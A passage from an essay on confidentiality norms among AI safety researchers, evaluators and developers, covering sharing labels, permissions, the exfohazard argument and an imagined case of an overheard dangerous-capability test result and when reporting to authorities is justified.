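Most conversations between organizations don't involve wrongdoing, and a few habits could prevent many disputes. The simplest is to say how widely a finding may be shared before discussing it. Cybersecurity teams already use a set of labels for this, the Traffic Light Protocol. Red information stays with the people in the conversation. Amber information can be shared within the recipient's organization, and sometimes with its clients, but only with people who need to know it. Green information can go to the wider professional community,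 and clear information to anyone.

A researcher who is told that a finding is "red" can decline to hear it. This is sometimes wise, because a person working on a similar idea may later have trouble proving that they thought of it independently. But labels make casual conversation stilted, and nervous people will overuse red. Colleagues could instead agree to treat anything unpublished as amber unless somebody specifies otherwise. The better-known Chatham House Rule would be a mistake here. It lets listeners repeat what they heard as long as they don't identify the speaker, but a jailbreak works whether or not anyone knows who it came from.

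Organizations that work together should each name a contact who can answer questions about what people may share. Their staff then don't have to guess, and a worried outsider knows whom to call. But a contact who is a lawyer may refuse everything, and one who is busy may answer too late. A deputy and a deadline for replies would help with delays. Korbak's case shows that being the contact offers little protection if the employer hasn't defined the job. He was METR's technical contact at OpenAI and, by his account, the company fired him for how he did the job.

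For routine exchanges, employees should get written permission in advance. OpenAI could have given Korbak a page listing the records METR could see, the subjects he could discuss freely and the person who would decide anything else. Requiring approval for every message would have made the investigation unworkable, especially if the policies kept changing. General permission for a category of information, with a date for renewing it, is more practical. The page would also protect the company, which could point to it if an employee shared more than it allowed.

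Balesni's account shows why the permission should be in writing. He understood that senior people supported his talks with other companies, but support for a project can mean anything from approving its aim to approving each document. The letter doesn't specify what form the support took.

People should also record whom they told. If a company later discovers a leak, it can then question five people instead of fifty, and anyone wrongly accused has evidence to point to. The record has to be brief, because a log of secrets is worth stealing. Conjecture noticed this problem with its access lists. "Discussed monitoring results with Grace, amber, May 4" is enough. Employees may reasonably fear that a manager will search the log for critics. It should therefore leave out protected reports to regulators, and only people investigating a specific leak should be able to read it.

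### Respecting another person's judgment of a hazard

Safety researchers disagree so much about how AI could cause a catastrophe that one may tell another something they consider dangerous to spread, and the other may think it trivial or plainly wrong. The online essay *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* argues that the listener should keep the information private even if they don't think it is dangerous. An "exfohazard" is information that is safe for one person to know but dangerous if it spreads widely, such as an insight that would speed up AI development.

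The argument depends on what happens if all researchers feel free to repeat whatever they personally think is harmless. One of them probably has a view of the danger that is close to correct, but most of the others don't find it convincing, so they will repeat the dangerous idea along with the rest. This is a version of the unilateralist's curse, because a single listener who thinks the idea is harmless can spread it. Researchers may instead learn to confide only in people who already agree with them, and then nobody gets useful criticism.

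Taken literally, the rule would let anyone stop others from discussing a topic by calling it an information hazard. The essay gives the example of a stranger who says this about birds and tells you never to mention them again. The essay therefore exempts anything you already knew or later discover through your own work. With this exception, telling you a secret doesn't make you more likely to spread it or stop you from discussing what you would have known anyway.

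It is hard to prove, even to yourself, that you discovered something independently, because, as the essay notes, knowing a secret may steer your research toward finding it again. A dated note of what you knew before the conversation would help. One commenter suggested a more flexible version, in which the person who told you an idea could ask for only a week's silence if you would have worked it out a week later without help. This is fairer in principle, but most researchers would underestimate how long they would have taken.

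Another commenter asked whether they would have to keep quiet about Alice's research if Bob, who had nothing to do with it, thought it was dangerous. The answer was no, because only the person who told you a secret can restrict you from sharing it. Critics also objected that this is just ordinary secret-keeping. The reply was that people treat a personal secret as belonging to whoever confided it, but feel entitled to judge for themselves whether an idea they're told is dangerous really is.

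The rule works well for ideas and jailbreaks but badly when the source benefits from silence. An employee of an AI company, for example, could call an embarrassing test result hazardous and so oblige everyone present to keep quiet about it. Listeners should still keep the technical details private, but a promise not to spread a hazard shouldn't stop them from warning the affected company or reporting wrongdoing to the authorities. They should ideally mention these exceptions before hearing the secret, because a source who learns of them afterwards may reasonably feel cheated.

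### A result overheard at lunch

Suppose Owen works for Calder, an imaginary AI developer in California, and Grace works for an evaluator that tests Calder's models under contract. Over lunch in a shared office, Owen tells Grace that Calder's next model has crossed the company's danger threshold for biology. The launch is three weeks away. Nadia, a visiting researcher from a small nonprofit, overhears it all from the next table.

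Nadia should speak up at once, even if it is embarrassing. Saying "I can hear you" may stop Owen before he explains which tasks the model can do. If he has already finished, she should tell him privately what she heard, so that Calder knows how far the information has gone. She can tell the contact at her nonprofit that she overheard something confidential, but she shouldn't describe the result. Her director might want to know it, especially if the nonprofit is about to publish a report on Calder, but loyalty to her employer doesn't justify using somebody else's secret.

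Owen should report his mistake to Calder that day. The company needs to know who was present, what he revealed and whether any of it would help an attacker. He will be more willing to report it if Calder treats honest mistakes leniently. Wang says she reported her accidental click within minutes and lost her job anyway. If colleagues believe her, some may not report the next accident. A company that fired someone partly for other violations would benefit from telling its staff so.

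Grace may have permission to see the result, but Owen still shouldn't have discussed it in a dining room. She should tell her evaluator's contact about the conversation and request the test records from Calder through the usual channel. Otherwise she might rely on an inaccurate lunchtime summary, or put something in her report that she was never supposed to know.

The people running the office don't need to learn the result. They can offer Owen a private room next time and remind everyone of the rules without naming him.

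That evening, Nadia has dinner with Ben, an old friend who works for one of Calder's competitors. He asks if she has heard anything about Calder's new model. If she normally gossips about Calder but refuses tonight, Ben will guess that something has happened. Her best answer is that she doesn't repeat what she hears at the office. This works only if she says it every time, even when she has heard nothing. Ben should then drop the subject.

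So far, no one has a duty to the public that requires breaking a confidence. Safety testing is meant to find dangerous capabilities before launch, and Calder may spend the next three weeks adding safeguards. Nadia also heard only part of a conversation. Owen might have been describing a preliminary test or a version of the model whose safeguards the testers had deliberately removed.

Suppose Owen also tells Grace that Calder's managers plan to launch without new safeguards and leave the result out of the safety report. Owen can raise this with someone at Calder with authority to investigate, use the company's anonymous channel or go to the attorney general. If assessing such risks is part of his job, California's frontier AI law probably protects him. He should talk to a lawyer first and keep a dated record of his concerns, but he shouldn't take home confidential documents that he doesn't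 need for his report.

Grace has a harder choice because the frontier AI law protects only a developer's own employees. Calder could end its contract with her evaluator, and the evaluator would lose the income and the access. She should take the matter to her managers, who can raise it with Calder's board and warn that they won't endorse a safety report that omits the result. If Calder goes ahead, the evaluator can inform the government. A well-written contract would explicitly allow that.

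Nadia has probably signed nothing with Calder, though she may have promised the office to keep overheard information private. That promise was meant to let people work near each other without fear of gossip, and it shouldn't stop her from reporting a serious public danger. She could first tell Calder's safety team what she heard and ask whether it's true. If she doesn't get a convincing answer within a few days, she should go to the attorney general or a federal authority that can demand the records. She should make clear that she overheard the claim and has seen no evidence.

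Posting the story online would be much riskier. Nadia heard only a fragment of somebody else's conversation and might have misunderstood it, and attackers would learn which model to try as soon as it was released. If the authorities did nothing and the launch was only days away, she might still be justified in revealing that Calder had a troubling test result, without describing the tasks. Even then, few people in the field would speak freely near her again. Going public would be even riskier for Owen, because Calder could fire him and the whistleblower laws would probably not protect him.
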